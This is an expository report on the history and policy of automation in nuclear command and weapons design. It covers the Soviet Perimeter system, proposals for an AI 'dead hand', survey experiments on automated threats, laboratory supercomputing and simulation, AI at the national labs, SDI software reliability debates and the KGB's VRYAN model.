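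Condition A provides considerable protection, because a false sensor reading on a quiet day could not start the sequence. The other conditions are less independent than they look. A single accidental explosion near Moscow could both set off the sensors and cut the link to the General Staff. The crew's decision, H, would then be the only check left, and the crew might know little beyond what the same sensors showed. They could still decide to wait, which a machine following the rule could not do.

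Perimeter also gave Soviet leaders less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, provided they believed that retaliation would follow their deaths. This is the best argument for the system as a safety measure, though it shifts some of the risk of a mistaken launch from the leaders to the crew in the bunker.

### Was there a version without people?

The main accounts agree that Perimeter existed, that it used command rockets, and that leaders had to activate it beforehand. They disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever built a version that could launch without a duty crew.

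Several of the Soviet interviewees said the Soviet Union had deployed an automatic trigger, to be activated only in a crisis. Colonel-General Andrian Danilevich, also interviewed, said it had explored such systems but halted their development as too dangerous and unreliable. Blair wrote that radio stations near Moscow could launch the command rockets by remote control, which could in turn launch nearly the whole Russian missile force "without human intervention". David Hoffman, an American journalist whose book *The Dead Hand* did much to publicize the system, described it as "ultrafast and automated" once the leaders had given the order.

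The strongest evidence against an automatic version is a Soviet document from 1985, which Podvig (2006) published in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party department for military industry, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system". Under the proposal, leaders would activate the system in a crisis and notify the adversary. An official in his position is unlikely to have lobbied for a system the country already had. Podvig concludes that the automatic system was never built and, in his later paper, that Soviet command never operated in that mode.

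Some of the disagreement may come from the phrase "without human intervention". Podvig replied to Blair that missiles could leave their silos without any action by local crews, but that this had little to do with an automatic decision to retaliate. A command rocket that bypasses the crews can still depend on a person in the bunker. Hoffman's phrase is ambiguous in the same way, because a system can be very fast and automated after somebody has given an order.

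The interviewees who described an automatic trigger can't be dismissed, because they were in a position to know. But they were speaking from memory, while Belyakov was writing at the time, so his complaint is better evidence about 1985, although it can't show what happened afterwards. Podvig himself says that nobody outside knows how much freedom the operators of the reserve post had. Most likely, no state has given a machine the final decision to launch nuclear weapons. If IEEE Spectrum's account is right, however, the Soviet Union did give a machine the very unusual job of deciding when launch authority had passed from the national leaders to the people in the bunker.

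### The American rockets

The United States had command rockets too. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System, which served from the 1960s until 1991, eventually put radio transmitters on a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri. Officers would record a launch order in the transmitter and fire the missile, and the transmitter would broadcast the order to nuclear forces across a large area.

*The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* (Reiner and Wehsener, 2019) treats the two systems as similar, but reports that the United States never built its rockets into anything like a dead hand, for fear of accidents. In the American system, people decided that an order was needed and recorded it, with no sensors testing whether the President was dead. The bomber, submarine and missile crews who heard the order would then authenticate it and act.

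American leaders also feared decapitation. Schwartz and Horowitz note that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to military commanders in various circumstances. An American commander would therefore have had to judge whether those circumstances had arisen, a judgement that the Soviet Union left at least partly to Perimeter's sensors. Since both countries had similar rockets, the difference between them came from decisions about authority rather than from the technology.

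Delegating the launch decision to commanders has its own danger, because they may be mistaken or disobedient. But they can consider evidence that no designer thought to include in an automated system, such as a call from a surviving minister on an ordinary telephone.

### A dead hand for the United States?

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed going further than the Soviet Union had. They argue that new weapons are leaving the President too little time to respond. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, and ballistic missiles cut that to half an hour or less. A hypersonic cruise missile, flying at more than five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive undetected.

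They discuss three other options. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways, but it would have to accept enormous losses before responding. It could strike first if intelligence showed an imminent attack. Or it could place its own fast missiles near its adversaries, in the hope that shared danger would lead everyone to negotiate. This last option would fail if one nuclear power refused to take part.

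Lowther and McGiffin's remaining option is a command system based on AI. The President would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks. The system would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. They point out that this would do more than Perimeter, because the machine would choose the response from its own assessment of the incoming threat. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarised the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button.

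That summary is fair to the system they describe, but they support it more hesitantly than their title suggests. They concede that AI has failed many times. They also see a problem with training, since a program can't learn from repeated nuclear wars the way it can learn the board game Go from repeated games. They end by saying their main concern is that the time to decide is shrinking, whichever remedy the country chooses.

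O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, rejects both the claimed problem and the proposed solution. He argues that a Russian hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long route and so gives the President more time. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo could threaten ports but could hardly reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast are a real danger to Washington, but they have been for decades. American missile submarines would survive all of these weapons.

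He also doubts that software could judge an attack. A Go program has complete information about the board, but in a war an enemy would feed false data to sensors and destroy some of them and their communication links. A program might launch by mistake if it acted on unclear evidence, but waiting for better evidence would lose the speed it was built for. He does want AI to help analysts. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but analysts connected them only in January 1963, after the missile crisis ended. Software that linked such reports quickly could have helped while leaving every decision with people.

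O'Brien's argument about warning time is stronger on gliders than on cruise missiles close to Washington. On those missiles, he mostly shows that the problem is old. He suggests long-standing remedies such as mobile command posts, spare communications and refuelling the President's aircraft in flight. Submarines could also carry a letter telling their captains what to do if the government had been destroyed. These measures address the danger that the President might die or lose contact, the part of the problem that submarines at sea do not solve by themselves.

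The proposal also drops Perimeter's best safeguard, which was to wait until nuclear weapons had exploded and contact with the leaders had failed. Lowther and McGiffin's system would assess the inbound weapons, so it could launch on a warning alone. In the inequality above, it would launch at a lower p than Perimeter required, and nobody could use the remaining minutes to check whether the warning was false.

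Reiner and Wehsener also see no need for a dead hand, but they think the argument over one distracts from less dramatic uses of AI. They used public sources to identify 99 component systems of American nuclear command. Interviews with specialists suggested that deep learning could plausibly be used in about 39 per cent of them, such as those for signal processing and communications, though no designer had told them of any plan to use it there. They worry that errors might accumulate as many such components pass information upwards, even if a person still made the launch decision.

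### Would an automated threat work?

Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation for defence, but Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether an aggressor could use it for blackmail. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if the other side can retaliate, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Thomas Schelling, an American strategist and economist, compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. A leader who gave the launch decision to a machine might gain the same advantage.

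The experiments used a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Participants first read an ambiguous warning that did not mention nuclear use, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets. Putin kept control of the launch in one version of the explicit threat, while in the other Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its sensors detected a NATO attack. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon and said whether Britain should defy Putin's warning anyway.

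The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 British participants, and about half saw each explicit threat. The automated version ended with the statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Since a real system might include an override, this statement may have made the contrast unrealistically strong, so the researchers removed it and its counterpart in the other version for a second survey of about 1,060 people in February 2024. In October 2024 they surveyed 117 members of parliament (MPs) using the milder wording. Because this group was small, each MP saw both explicit threats, in random order.

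| Effect of automation, compared with an explicit threat under Putin's control | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Higher estimated chance of nuclear use | Yes, by about 12 points | Yes | No clear effect (0.6 points) |
| Less willing to cross Putin's line | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Higher estimated risk of an accidental launch | Yes, by about 13 points | Yes | No clear effect (1.6 points) |

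In the first survey, 20 per cent of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the non-automated one. In the second, automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant. The MPs, by contrast, thought nuclear use about equally likely under both threats (38.5 and 39.1 per cent) but were less willing to defy the automated one.

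This inconsistency is a problem for the steering-wheel argument, which holds that automation makes people back down because it makes the threat more believable. The MPs were more willing to back down when the threat was automated, even though they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved and preferred to avoid the worst outcome, or that they may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment did not test either.

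Automating the threat also had a small effect on MPs, raising their average opposition to crossing the line by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The 9-percentage-point figure comes from reducing that scale to support or no support, and represents about ten people in a group of 117. Making the threat explicit mattered more than automating it. Opposition rose by 0.39 points when Putin made an explicit threat that he controlled himself and by 0.56 when he automated it, so the explicit threat alone accounted for about 70 per cent of the increase.

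In the first survey, Russia's explicit threats in the story also made the public more hostile to Russia, more willing to raise military spending and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. Automating the threat did not significantly add to these reactions, perhaps because they were already strong.

In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects meaningful but modest and advise NATO countries not to automate their own launches. They recommend a binding ban on automated launch, which would go beyond current pledges of human control, and forces that can survive a first strike.

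The experiments did not test whether a government could convince its enemies that it had automated its launch. Such a government would want them to know, as Belyakov recognised when he proposed notifying the adversary, but it would be unlikely to show them the program in case they found a weakness. If automated threats worked, a government could also claim to have such a system while keeping control itself. The participants did not have to worry about a bluff, because in the story they were given, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on.

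## Why did the weapons laboratories take up new computers so readily?

The laboratories that design American warheads have replaced their computers far more often than the commands that would order a launch have replaced theirs. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, installed 100 supercomputers between 1952 and 2014, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *100 supercomputers later, Los Alamos still supports national security mission* (2014). Livermore, a rival laboratory founded in California in 1952, ordered its first computer before it officially opened, according to the Department of Energy's *TIMELINE* (2015). A third laboratory, Sandia, fits the warheads to the missiles and aircraft that carry them.

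### The first calculations

During the Second World War, the "computers" at Los Alamos were people. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, scientists' wives, members of the Women's Army Corps and local civilians did the sums on mechanical calculators. Punched-card machines later helped them. These methods were enough for the first atomic bombs. But Edward Teller, a physicist at the laboratory, was already working on a hydrogen bomb, which would draw energy from the fusion of light atoms and needed much more calculation.

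ENIAC, an early electronic computer at the University of Pennsylvania, was meant for artillery tables, but its first real problem was a greatly simplified model of how a fusion weapon might ignite, according to Haigh, Priestley and Rope's *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*. A Los Alamos team ran the model in late 1945 and early 1946, before the machine was fully operational. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie writes in *Knowing Machines* that the starting values filled a million punched cards.

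Experiments could not replace this calculation. Galison, a historian of physics, points out that designers of fission weapons could study a working reactor, but nobody had a controlled example of fusion to measure.

The next big calculation used the Monte Carlo method, which the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann worked out in 1946. Physicists could estimate how likely one neutron inside a weapon was to escape, bounce off an atom, be absorbed, or split an atom and release more neutrons, but they could not solve the equations for all the neutrons together. A Monte Carlo program therefore follows a sample of neutrons and uses random numbers to determine what happens to each. On ENIAC, each card described one neutron. The machine read the card, calculated how far the neutron would travel and what it would do next, and punched the result on new cards, which operators fed back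 in.

The random error in such a calculation is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. If 100 neutrons give an answer accurate to about 10 per cent, it takes 400 to reach 5 per cent and 10,000 to reach 1 per cent. The method could therefore use any amount of computing power.

Los Alamos National Laboratory says the method was first used for the hydrogen bomb, but Haigh and colleagues, who reconstructed the programs from the original documents, found that the 1948 ENIAC runs simulated fission. The spring run produced over 20,000 cards and the autumn run about 100,000. In February 1949, Ulam reported that one of the autumn results was wrong and that the team would have to repeat the problem. The head of the laboratory's theoretical division complained that ENIAC was still at an experimental stage for serious work. Los Alamos kept using it anyway, because the mistake had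 only delayed the work.

### Buying the fastest machine

The laboratories' other main type of calculation divides a weapon into small cells and works out how conditions in each cell change from one instant to the next. The work grew quickly, according to MacKenzie's figures.

| | Early 1960s | About 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 2,500, in two dimensions | 125,000, in three dimensions |
| Quantities tracked in each cell | About 15 | 200–300 |
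| Operations per cell at each time step | 200 | 20,000 |
| Operations for one time step | 500,000 | 2.5 billion |

Both versions divide each dimension into 50 parts. Doubling that to 100 in the three-dimensional model would multiply the number of cells by eight. Run times changed much less, because designers tended to choose problems that would finish overnight or in some other convenient slot. A faster computer therefore gave them a more detailed answer in about the same time, without changing anyone's job.

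In the mid-1950s Livermore asked industry for a computer a hundred times as powerful as any available, built with transistors instead of vacuum tubes. Remington Rand offered to build it for $2.85 million but spent $19 million. IBM sold Los Alamos a rival design, Stretch, below cost, and the machine missed IBM's performance target. Four of the eight Stretch computers sold went to nuclear research. The National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005) notes that ideas from Stretch later appeared in IBM's very successful commercial machines.

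The laboratories also took risks on young companies. Livermore bought a Control Data 6600 well before the machine worked, which helped the company finish it. In 1976 Cray Research lent its first Cray-1 to Los Alamos free for six months, because government rules forbade buying an unaccredited machine.

MacKenzie's article *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories* concludes that the laboratories did much to define what a supercomputer is, but had less effect on particular designs. The National Security Agency, which breaks codes, was also an important customer, and the National Research Council names it as the main sponsor of the fastest computers for most of the 1950s.

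Some purchases went badly. Livermore's STAR-100, ordered from Control Data in the 1960s, was so hard to program that one scientist complained, "For seven goddamn years we didn't do any physics". Los Alamos had refused to buy one, so the mistake affected only one laboratory. By contrast, every headquarters that received the Pentagon's standard command computers had the same weakness.

The laboratories' scientists had a large say in buying the computers they wanted, and they knew what they would run on them. They also had unusually good political connections. Livermore's leaders had friends on the congressional committee for atomic energy, and Teller lobbied for the CDC 6600. In the 1970s the committee was abolished and purchasing rules became stricter, and MacKenzie reports that the laboratories found it harder to sponsor new machines directly. Enthusiasm for computers therefore only partly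 explains why the laboratories took them up more readily than the military commands did.

### Simulation in place of explosions

The United States exploded about 40 test devices a year in the 1960s and never more than 20 a year after 1971, then stopped testing in 1992. By then, according to MacKenzie, designers increasingly valued tests as a way to check their computer programs, which they call codes. The government responded to the end of testing with the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which the National Academies describe as combining large experimental facilities with a major investment in simulation.

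The new simulations had to be three-dimensional partly because the weapons were ageing. A new weapon may be nearly symmetrical, but Charles McMillan, then director of Los Alamos, said in a statement quoted by The Next Platform that ageing tends to introduce irregularities that a simpler model would miss. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2002) reports that a three-dimensional simulation of a hydrogen bomb's first stage took 1,000 processors 492 hours, or nearly three weeks. In late 2001, Livermore and Los Alamos simulated both stages together.

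Scientists can check such a result in several ways. They can run the code on a weapon that the country exploded decades ago and compare the output with the measurements. A good match is stronger evidence if they did not use that test to adjust the code. They can also check parts of the physics in the laboratory, with powerful lasers or with X-ray pictures of mock weapons that produce no nuclear explosion. Los Alamos and Livermore maintain separate codes and can criticise each other's conclusions. Each year the laboratory directors must report on the condition of the weapons and say whether resolving a problem requires a nuclear test.

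These checks need a common measure. In 2001 the laboratories began developing one called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) endorsed it as its principal method, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*. Scientists first identify conditions that the weapon must meet at each stage in order to work. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government and who reviewed the method in 2005, calls these conditions "gates". The margin M is the distance between the expected value and the minimum acceptable one, and U is the uncertainty. The requirement is

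M / U > 1

Suppose a traveller has to catch a train at 9:00 and expects to reach the platform at 8:48, which leaves a margin of 12 minutes. Her bus could be 8 minutes late and her walk could take 6 minutes longer than usual. If the two delays are independent, she can combine them as √(8² + 6²) = 10 minutes, and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 12/10 = 1.2. If rain would slow both, she should add them in full, which gives an uncertainty of 14 minutes and a ratio of 12/14, or about 0.86, which fails because it is below 1.

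A laboratory can improve a low ratio of margin to uncertainty by changing a component to gain margin or by running more experiments to reduce uncertainty. The National Academies found that comparing margin with uncertainty in this way helped designers decide how much margin is enough and where to spend money.

But a ratio above one guarantees nothing if U is wrong. A road closure that the traveller never considered is missing from both her 10 minutes and her 14. When the National Academies reviewed the method, a senior manager at Sandia described quantifying uncertainty as a goal and not yet a reality. The National Research Council concluded that QMU does not replace the older methods of assessment, so the laboratories still depend on expert judgement.

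### Can judgement survive without tests?

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who has studied American weapons scientists since the 1980s, doubts that expert judgement can be passed on so easily. In *Designed for death*, an interview with the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, he says that until 1992 all laboratory life centred on designing and testing weapons. Designers predicted what a device would do, then tested it to see whether they were right. A scientist trained only on simulations never gets to check predictions against a real explosion. The MIT Press Reader's *Virtual Nuclear Weapons Design and the Blur of Reality* describes a Livermore designer who regretted having had only one "physical verification" of his work, when he paced out the crater after a test.

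The problem grows with time, since a designer who was 30 at the last test is 64 in 2026. It also weakens an early argument for ending tests, which relied on designers who are now retiring. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* recounts that Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer, told Congress that experienced designers could keep the weapons reliable, provided the country could also remanufacture them.

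In the laboratories' favour, much of the work had become routine before testing ended. Gusterson (2005) writes that weapon design advanced in small steps in the 1970s and 1980s, and MacKenzie found that by the later 1980s even a 10 per cent improvement was hard to achieve. Looking after a familiar weapon probably takes less judgement than inventing a new one. *Structure, not scientists to blame for Los Alamos failings* (2011) reports that Gusterson blamed much of the later trouble on policy decisions and poor management, which he thought had badly damaged the laboratory.

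His objection therefore matters most for designs that differ from anything the country has tested. More than thirty years without a known failure cannot settle it, because the country has not exploded a weapon in that time to check the predictions.

### AI at the laboratories

In January 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced that the company would install one of its reasoning models, LLMs trained to work through a problem in steps, on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer. The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network, and by August the machine was running OpenAI's o3 model for researchers from all three weapons laboratories, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Executive Gov lists the ageing of plutonium among the research topics.

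A learned model can also imitate a physics code. Scientists run the code many times with different inputs, fit a model to the results and use it to estimate results for other inputs. If one run takes three hours, trying 10,000 designs on one machine would take more than three years. Scientists could instead run 500 designs in about two months, use the fitted model to estimate all 10,000 in moments, and run the best ten through the full code in 30 hours. The last step matters because the model may be badly wrong about designs unlike the 500 it learned from. The full code can catch those errors, but the model will also learn any mistake in the code itself, and this check won't reveal it.

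In June 2026 NNSA announced Aires Tide, a test vehicle that its scientists developed with AI and 3D printing, and said these methods had sharply reduced the time and cost. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Brandon Williams (2026), who heads the agency, explains that the vehicle measures the conditions a weapon would meet on its way to a target. He also wants AI to improve warhead designs, while leaving experts accountable for the results. Aires Tide is limited evidence that AI can do this, because engineers can test a vehicle in flight but cannot explode a new warhead under the present testing moratorium.

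The laboratories no longer lead the market as they did when Livermore ordered its transistor machine. According to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, Williams told a conference that the government "can no longer set the pace" and could not keep up on a purchasing cycle of five to seven years. The military's early command systems took about that long to enter service. His agency now rents some of its computing. NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service, developed with Amazon, that can hold secret weapons data.

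Following industry has a drawback for physicists. Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers* reports that managers at Sandia worry about chips designed mainly for AI. Physics codes need double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits, so that rounding errors do not build up over billions of steps. AI benefits much less from double precision, and by some measures Nvidia's new Rubin chips are worse at it than their predecessors. Los Alamos has nevertheless chosen Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform for its next two supercomputers, Mission and Vision, which are meant to run simulations and AI agents on the same equipment. *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) reports that they are expected in 2027 and 2028.

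### Time to check

A weapons designer who doubts an answer from o3 can run the physics code, look up old test data or ask a colleague at the rival laboratory, and can take a month to do it. An officer at a warning centre has only minutes to judge an alert, and has no records of real nuclear missile attacks to compare with the screen. Designers can also repeat a calculation safely, as Ulam's colleagues did when they found an error in 1949. Repeating a result at a warning centre can be dangerous. In June 1980, NORAD ran its faulty computers again to reproduce a false alarm, and bomber crews started their engines.

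This difference makes the laboratories a safer place to try AI, but an error that gets past their checks could be very serious, because a fault in a warhead design affects every warhead built from it.

The checks also take time, which NNSA is trying to save. Williams wants new weapons soon enough to influence adversaries' decisions, and Bennet quotes him as saying that the new supercomputers would cut the time for discovery "from months to minutes". Experiments and reviews by rival teams will not speed up nearly as much. If design takes minutes and checking still takes months, managers will have a strong reason to cut the checking.

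## What became of the attempts to use AI for nuclear strategy in the 1980s?

In the 1980s both superpowers were working on military computer systems whose answers would have been much harder to check than those used in weapons design, where designers can take months to check an answer. American researchers wanted computers to produce advice for commanders in battle and to aim weapons at nuclear missiles in flight. Soviet intelligence officers wanted a computer to estimate when the United States might be strong enough to attack.

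### Expert systems for commanders

Much of the military AI of the period was expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from human specialists. A developer might ask a naval staff officer how to replace a damaged ship and write down rules such as "if an escort loses its radar, look for another of the same class" and "prefer ships with fuel for ten days". The program linked the rules to reach a recommendation and could list the ones it had used.

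DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in October 1983 and planned to spend about $600 million in the first five years. The money paid for chips, parallel computers and research on vision, speech and reasoning. To give the research a military purpose, DARPA promised a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. The naval system would track both sides' forces, suggest what the enemy might do next, propose responses and estimate their results. DARPA also wrote in its plan that defence against nuclear missiles would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems, because people could not react fast enough.

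The results were more modest. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, an expert system called FRESH monitored the readiness of ships and suggested replacements when one became unavailable. This was useful to staff but fell far short of predicting an enemy's intentions. The self-driving vehicle moved slowly along test roads, and shadows could confuse it. DART, a planning tool that grew partly out of DARPA's work, helped schedule the movement of troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War. A separate DARPA project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, sought a way to retarget nuclear forces during a war.

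In *Strategic Computing* (2002), the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put the initiative's cost at about $1 billion over ten years and conclude that it did not achieve machine intelligence. Its managers had expected advances in chips, software and applications to build on one another, but these never connected as planned. Expert systems also remained narrow. Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, doubted their promise and cut funding for AI, and the agency increasingly turned to high-performance computing. The initiative offers little evidence about how AI would perform in nuclear command because it ended before anyone used its software for that purpose.

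### A defence that had to work the first time

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was meant to do this with sensors and weapons on the ground and in space. Its battle-management software would have to detect an attack, work out where it came from and what it threatened, and predict each missile's path. It would then have to tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets, aim them and determine whether each shot had worked.

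The best time to hit a missile is while its engines are burning, before it releases its warheads, but this phase lasts only a few minutes. Suppose an enemy launched 1,000 missiles together and the defence had three minutes to engage them. The software would have to assign a weapon to a new target five or six times a second. Each missile that survived might release ten warheads and ninety decoys, adding 100 objects to the later stages of the battle. A person could switch the system on and perhaps set its rules, but could not approve each shot.

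David Parnas, a computer scientist who had helped write software for a Navy attack aircraft, joined the panel that advised the SDI organisation on this software. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and explained his reasons in eight short essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas 1985). The New York Times (1985) reported that he had reached his conclusions after the panel's first meeting and that he did not object to weapons development in general.

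Parnas's argument starts with the specification, the statement of what a program must do. Programmers have to make assumptions about how a missile behaves to write software that recognises and tracks it. An enemy could change its missiles and decoys, and might reveal the change only on the day of the attack. A mathematical proof would not solve this problem, because it shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification might be wrong. The proofs he had seen also covered only programs of well under 500 lines.

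Testing might reveal the mistakes, but software is harder to test than most machines. An engineer who knows how far a beam bends under 10 tonnes and under 20 can estimate how far it will bend under 15. In a program, a tiny change in the input can make the computer follow different instructions and produce an entirely different result. A program with 50 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 36 years.

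Programmers rely on realistic trials. According to Parnas, even a minor change to a military aircraft's software required extensive ground tests and then flight tests, and faults still appeared in battle. SDI's programmers could not rehearse a full Soviet attack or know which sensors, computers and links would survive one. They could count on none of the conditions under which software can cope with damage: rare, independent and predictable failures, spare capacity, and deadlines that can be missed with little harm.

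Finally, large programs become reliable after installation because people use them, find faults and correct them. Parnas recalled programmers travelling by helicopter to Navy ships to make corrections, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. A nuclear war would be over before anyone could make such corrections, so the software would have to work in its first real battle.

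He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". This is a weaker claim than saying the software would certainly fail, but it was enough to defeat Reagan's purpose, because a government can't safely give up its own missiles without knowing whether its defence works. An enemy that fears the defence might work also has a reason to build more missiles.

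### The replies to Parnas

*Computing for SDI* (1985), a note from the computer files of John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", objects that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex program. That is true, but it does not answer Parnas's point about the specification, because a team could verify every line of a program and still have misjudged the decoys.

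The panel that Parnas had left, which became known as the Eastport Group, made a better reply in December 1985. It agreed that software for a tightly coordinated defence might be impossible to build reliably, and it criticised contractors for designing the weapons before the software. It proposed dividing the defence into groups of sensors and weapons that could fight with little help from one another. Programmers could then write smaller programs and test them separately, and the loss of one group would not disable the others.

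Without central coordination, some shots would be wasted. Suppose 100 perfectly accurate interceptors faced 100 missiles. A central computer could destroy all the missiles by assigning one interceptor to each. If each interceptor instead chose its target at random, about 37 missiles would escape because some interceptors would choose the same target. With 300 interceptors, about five would escape. A real design would waste fewer shots, for instance by giving each group of interceptors its own region. Buying extra interceptors may be worthwhile if it makes the software simpler.

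However, decentralisation protects best against faults that occur separately. If every group ran the same program and it mistook a new decoy for a warhead, they would all make the same mistake. Even if different teams wrote different programs, they might share a wrong assumption about the enemy. The groups would also have to exchange some information as missiles passed from one region to another, and nobody could test those exchanges under attack. The Eastport Group's proposal dealt well with the size of the software, but much less well with the missing specification and the lack of a realistic test.

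Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the dispute in *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988). Supporters had pointed to the telephone network as a huge, decentralised system that worked. The office noted that engineers could improve the telephone network through daily use, whereas a missile defence would not be used daily. It judged that the defence had a significant probability of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. This supports Parnas's main conclusion, though as a judgement of risk rather than a proof of impossibility. The United States never built the shield Reagan had described, so the judgement has not been tested in war.

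### Borning and launch on warning

Parnas's objections also reached the public through Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group that computer researchers in Palo Alto, California, started in 1981. Its members criticised DARPA's initiative in 1984, arguing that expert systems would be least reliable in the unforeseen situations for which the Pentagon most wanted them. In October 1985 the group helped organise a public debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on whether SDI's software was feasible.

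Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and a member of CPSR, applied similar reasoning to existing warning systems. His article *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987) used the false alarms at NORAD and other failures to show that a computer system can fail because a part breaks, designers overlook a situation, programmers make mistakes or operators do something nobody expected. Spare computers help when a part breaks, but not when they all run the same faulty program.

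Borning argued that a system whose failure could start a nuclear war must be more reliable than any other, and that no available method could show that a warning system met this standard. A simple calculation supports him. If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate, and none has occurred in T years, then with 95 per cent confidence their rate is below about

3 / T per year

Thirty years without a failure would therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below one in ten years. Showing that it is probably below one in a thousand years would take 3,000 years without a failure, with the system largely unchanged. Exercises can supply more evidence, but only about the situations their designers imagine. American and Soviet forces might also react to each other's alerts, and neither side could test that combined system.

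He wanted governments to avoid policies, above all launch on warning, that would make survival depend on computers being right within minutes. Officers had caught every serious false alarm, but launch on warning would give them less time to do so. He did not want the military to stop using computers to watch for attack.

His objection is more serious than the one to SDI, because launching on a false warning would start a war. A missile defence that failed during an attack would leave the country about as exposed as it had been without one.

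### A number for the balance of power

The Soviet programme looked for danger much earlier, before any missile was launched. American knowledge of it comes largely from *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was declassified in 2015. According to the review, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed a computer model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The model was called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The related intelligence operation is usually called RYAN.

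The model reportedly contained 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, chosen from the factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The state planning agency contributed secret figures on the budget, labour, natural resources and currency reserves. The computer combined all this into a single comparison, with American power fixed at 100:

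score = 100 × Soviet power / American power

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The Soviet score by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical; below this, the KGB and military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The score measured relative strength, but its users treated it as a measure of danger. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, and the comparison could not test that assumption. If American power grew by an eighth while Soviet power stayed the same, a score of 45 would fall to 40 (45 / 1.125 = 40). The drop would be the same whether the growth came from new missiles or a good year for the American computer industry, as long as both had the same weighted value.

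One partly censored passage of the review refers to a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but the Board found no evidence that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had made contingency plans based on the model. The Politburo reportedly received the model's results once a month, and the Board could not tell how much influence they had. The Board suspected that a numerical model appealed to Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers.

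The model may also have been partly right. Similar American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. Soviet planners had reason to feel vulnerable, but the inference that the United States would exploit that weakness was doubtful.

### How looking for signs could produce them

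RYAN also collected signs that an attack was near. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020), which draws on East European archives, lists some of them: unusually full car parks at government buildings, large blood drives, movements of museum treasures and the mass slaughter of livestock. The final list had 292 indicators. Most of these things also happen in peacetime. If each had a 2 per cent chance of appearing in a given month for an innocent reason, about six would appear in an average month. If they were independent, a month without any would come about once in thirty years.

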